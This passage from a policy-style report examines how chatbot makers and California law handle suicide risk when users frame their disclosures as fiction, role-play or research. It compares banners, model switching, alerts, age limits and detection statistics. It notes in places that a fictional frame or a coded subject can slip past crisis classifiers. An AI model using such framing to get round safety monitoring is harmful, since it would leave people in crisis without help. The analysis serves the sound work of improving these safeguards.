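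A system that scores the whole conversation can connect the goodbye with a disclosure from the day before. But someone who drafts a bleak novel over several months will also produce a long record of despair, so the system has to track whether the user, the narrator or a character is speaking. It could also miss a real risk if it notes early on that the user is a novelist and then treats later personal messages as drafts.

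The short notes on earlier danger that ChatGPT can now use are one version of this. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and reports that, in more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying here, because recording a character's words as the user's own would be a factual error. OpenAI doesn't say what kinds of errors it found.

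OpenAI also reports that its May 2026 updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% in long conversations. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first leaves four times as many failures. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but everyday chats probably include few novelists writing about suicide.

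### Showing help outside the character's voice

Showing a helpline in a notice from the app avoids the risk that the user mistakes it for part of the scene. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a pop-up link to a suicide prevention line that appears when a conversation touches on self-harm or suicide.

Anthropic's banner on Claude.ai is harder to avoid through framing, because its classifier flags fiction centred on suicide as well as possible disclosures. A user would have to disguise the subject itself, for example with a private code, to avoid the banner. The banner leads to ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries.

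A banner is still a weak response, because someone who has just said they are writing a story can easily dismiss it as an automatic reaction to a word. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the classifier is right or how many people follow the link. Anthropic also describes the detection system in its protocol as part of its own consumer app, so a companion app that another company builds on Claude might not have it.

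Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude showed crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 directly, and kept to that response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

### Switching to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking. The company did this because it says this model applies safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

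A frame may keep the first system from detecting distress, so that no switch happens. If the switch does happen, the new model receives a transcript full of the story, perhaps with instructions to stay in character, and may continue it. A company could remove those instructions and tell the new model why it is taking over. It would also need to tell the model how to respond, for instance with a protocol like the clinician-written one that Goel and colleagues tested.

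One of Anthropic's tests comes close to measuring the effect of switching models mid-conversation. Newer models continued real conversations about mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly. A model processes those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder for the model to respond differently.

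Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Changing the model can therefore help a great deal, but the choice of replacement matters, since Sonnet 4.5 still failed in about a quarter of cases. Opus 4.5 did better on this test than in Anthropic's ordinary long conversations, although Anthropic calls this test harder, so the two sets of conversations probably differ in other ways. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the conversations in this test involved a story or a persona.

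### Pausing or ending the role-play

A company can stop the character and let the chatbot keep talking, or it can stop both. Under AB 1988, a California bill described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), both would stop in some cases. After a first "credible crisis expression", the chatbot would have to show a warning that acknowledges the person's distress and gives the 988 line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the messages in context. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

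The bill doesn't name frames, but it takes some account of them. It would require operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, to identify a credible expression from its context, not from keywords alone. A good system should therefore not cut off a writer whose purpose is clear. Under a poor system, a novelist who pasted in two despairing passages over a weekend would lose access to the chatbot until a moderator intervened.

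With the pause, someone in crisis would disclose suicidal thoughts twice and then receive no further replies, which is close to what OpenAI prohibited in its 2025 rules for its models. The bill's supporters want to interrupt rumination and move the person towards human help, and a pause might do that for some people. But the committee's summary gives no deadline for the review, so someone who wrote at three in the morning might wait for hours. Ending only the role-play would probably keep much of the benefit, because the chatbot could keep talking with the person while they contacted someone.

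### Alerting a parent, a friend or a reviewer

OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025 that link a teenager's account to a parent's and send dangerous conversations to human reviewers (Axios, *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides*, 2025). Trusted Contact extended the idea to adults in May 2026.

Trusted Contact starts with automated monitoring, so if a frame hides the danger at that stage, the case doesn't reach the reviewers. When reviewers do get a case, they may notice things a classifier would miss, such as a character who has the same job as the user and is having the same kind of bad week. They can't see the user's life outside the chat, but the friend or relative often can, and may know that she really is writing a novel or that she has stopped going to work.

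The alert contains no transcript, so the contact can't judge the story for themselves, but they can ask the user about it. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect what someone is experiencing. The feature also works only if the user has set it up and the contact has accepted an invitation within a week, so it doesn't protect someone who has nobody to name. The user can also remove the contact at any time.

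### Keeping minors out of open-ended chats

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then, the company would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. The company also planned age checks and a filtered selection of characters. About 10% of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

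Character.AI explained its restriction by citing concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A classifier can flag a dangerous message, but it can't do much about a teenager who has come to depend on a character. The company restricted the continuing relationship but planned to let teenagers keep making videos and stories with characters. That seems a sensible place to draw the line if the main danger is that the user stops treating the character as invented.

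An age limit does not protect adults, and Sophie Rottenberg, Austin Gordon and Jonathan Gavalas were all adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about whether the age checks will work and whether the limit will address wider harms. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be 18 or over but relies on them to confirm their age at sign-up. It flags users who say in conversation that they are under 18, and said in late 2025 that it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

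### What the published tests cover

Companies have published more about how their models reply than about how well the surrounding systems detect danger. For example, OpenAI reported in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card (a safety report on the model) that GPT-5's score for conversations involving self-harm intent rose from 0.874 for the August version to 0.933 for the October version. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average use.

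OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT's replies about suicide followed its policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that this share rose from 77% to 91%, which means failures fell by more than half. But both figures measure replies from models that OpenAI has since replaced, and they don't show how often a classifier would have caught the remaining failures.

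None of these results has a separate score for stories, research claims or personas. Anthropic comes closest with its ambiguous test messages, but it publishes no score for them. OpenAI separates self-harm intent from requests for instructions in its system-card scores, but it doesn't mention frames in its May 2026 account of long conversations. A company could fill this gap with little extra work by running the same test conversations with and without a frame and publishing both detection rates, along with the false alarms.

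### What the law requires

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so general-purpose chatbots can qualify too.

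SB 243 has no provision on role-play or on claims that a conversation is fiction. It leaves open whether a line in the voice of the user's character counts as something the user has expressed, and whether a tragic scene counts as suicide content. An operator can easily avoid the first question by showing the referral either way. The second is harder because a cautious operator might refuse the scene. The law's closest provision to fiction exempts video-game characters, but only if they are limited to discussing the game and can't discuss self-harm.

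From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. False alarms and real detections will both raise that number, so it won't show whether the safeguards work.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a stricter law for children, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's rules for minors, and its main duties start in July 2027.

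Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. Lecher describes the alert to parents as mandatory, but the statute lets operators choose the helpline instead. An operator that mistakes a disclosure for a story may never make that determination, and the law's crisis rules don't specify how operators should treat a story.

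Other parts of SB 1119 may fill some of that gap. Before releasing a chatbot that children can use, an operator must assess reasonably foreseeable harms to them and take steps to reduce the risks. After the publicity around the Raine case, an operator would find it hard to argue that nobody could foresee a child falsely claiming that a request was for fiction. Independent auditors will also check whether operators comply.

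The law addresses personas more directly. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest" in a child, claiming to be human, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The word "simulating" probably means a company couldn't defend a romance with a 14-year-old by calling it role-play. By default, chat sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next. The memory rule exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so it should still allow notes on earlier danger.

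MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws, including California, and says that all the laws require a protocol for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its overview describes no rule on stories or research claims, though most of the laws exempt AI features in video games. The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* says that Oregon's law also requires operators to prevent simulated romance with minors.

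### False alarms, privacy and people who stop confiding

Few users are in serious danger, so even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms. OpenAI says such mental-health conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report* gives the company's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

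Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those 1,500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only 12% of its flags would be right. That is accurate enough for showing a banner but not nearly accurate enough for alerting parents. Human review at ten minutes per case would take nearly 50 full-time reviewers for every million users. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% would make 57% of flags correct, but writers of dark fiction would probably make up an unusually large share of the people still wrongly flagged.

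OpenAI's estimate also covers only explicit signs, so it may leave out people who speak about themselves through a character. A stricter threshold would probably miss more of them.

Monitoring whole conversations intrudes on privacy even when it triggers no alarm, because software must process everything a person says and may keep notes on their worst moments. A false alarm can expose a draft or a private fantasy to a stranger at the company. SB 1119 also requires operators to keep some records of children's conversations about self-harm for at least three years. Those records could help a family find out what happened, but a teenager might be horrified to learn they exist.

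Alerts may also stop some people from confiding. Sophie Rottenberg told a chatbot things she kept from her therapist, and part of the appeal for someone like her may be that doing so has no consequences. SB 1119 requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. The warning is fair, but it gives a teenager a new reason to present her own thoughts as a fictional character's. Alerts could therefore lead to more disclosures in the form of fiction, which are harder for automated systems to interpret.

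Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. Companies can limit it by letting people choose who receives an alert and by saying exactly what the alert will contain, as OpenAI does for adults. Children usually don't have the same choice about whether their parents are contacted. SB 1119 directs operators not to notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, but a company may know very little about the child's home. For a teenager whose trouble is at home, a direct connection to a helpline is probably safer.
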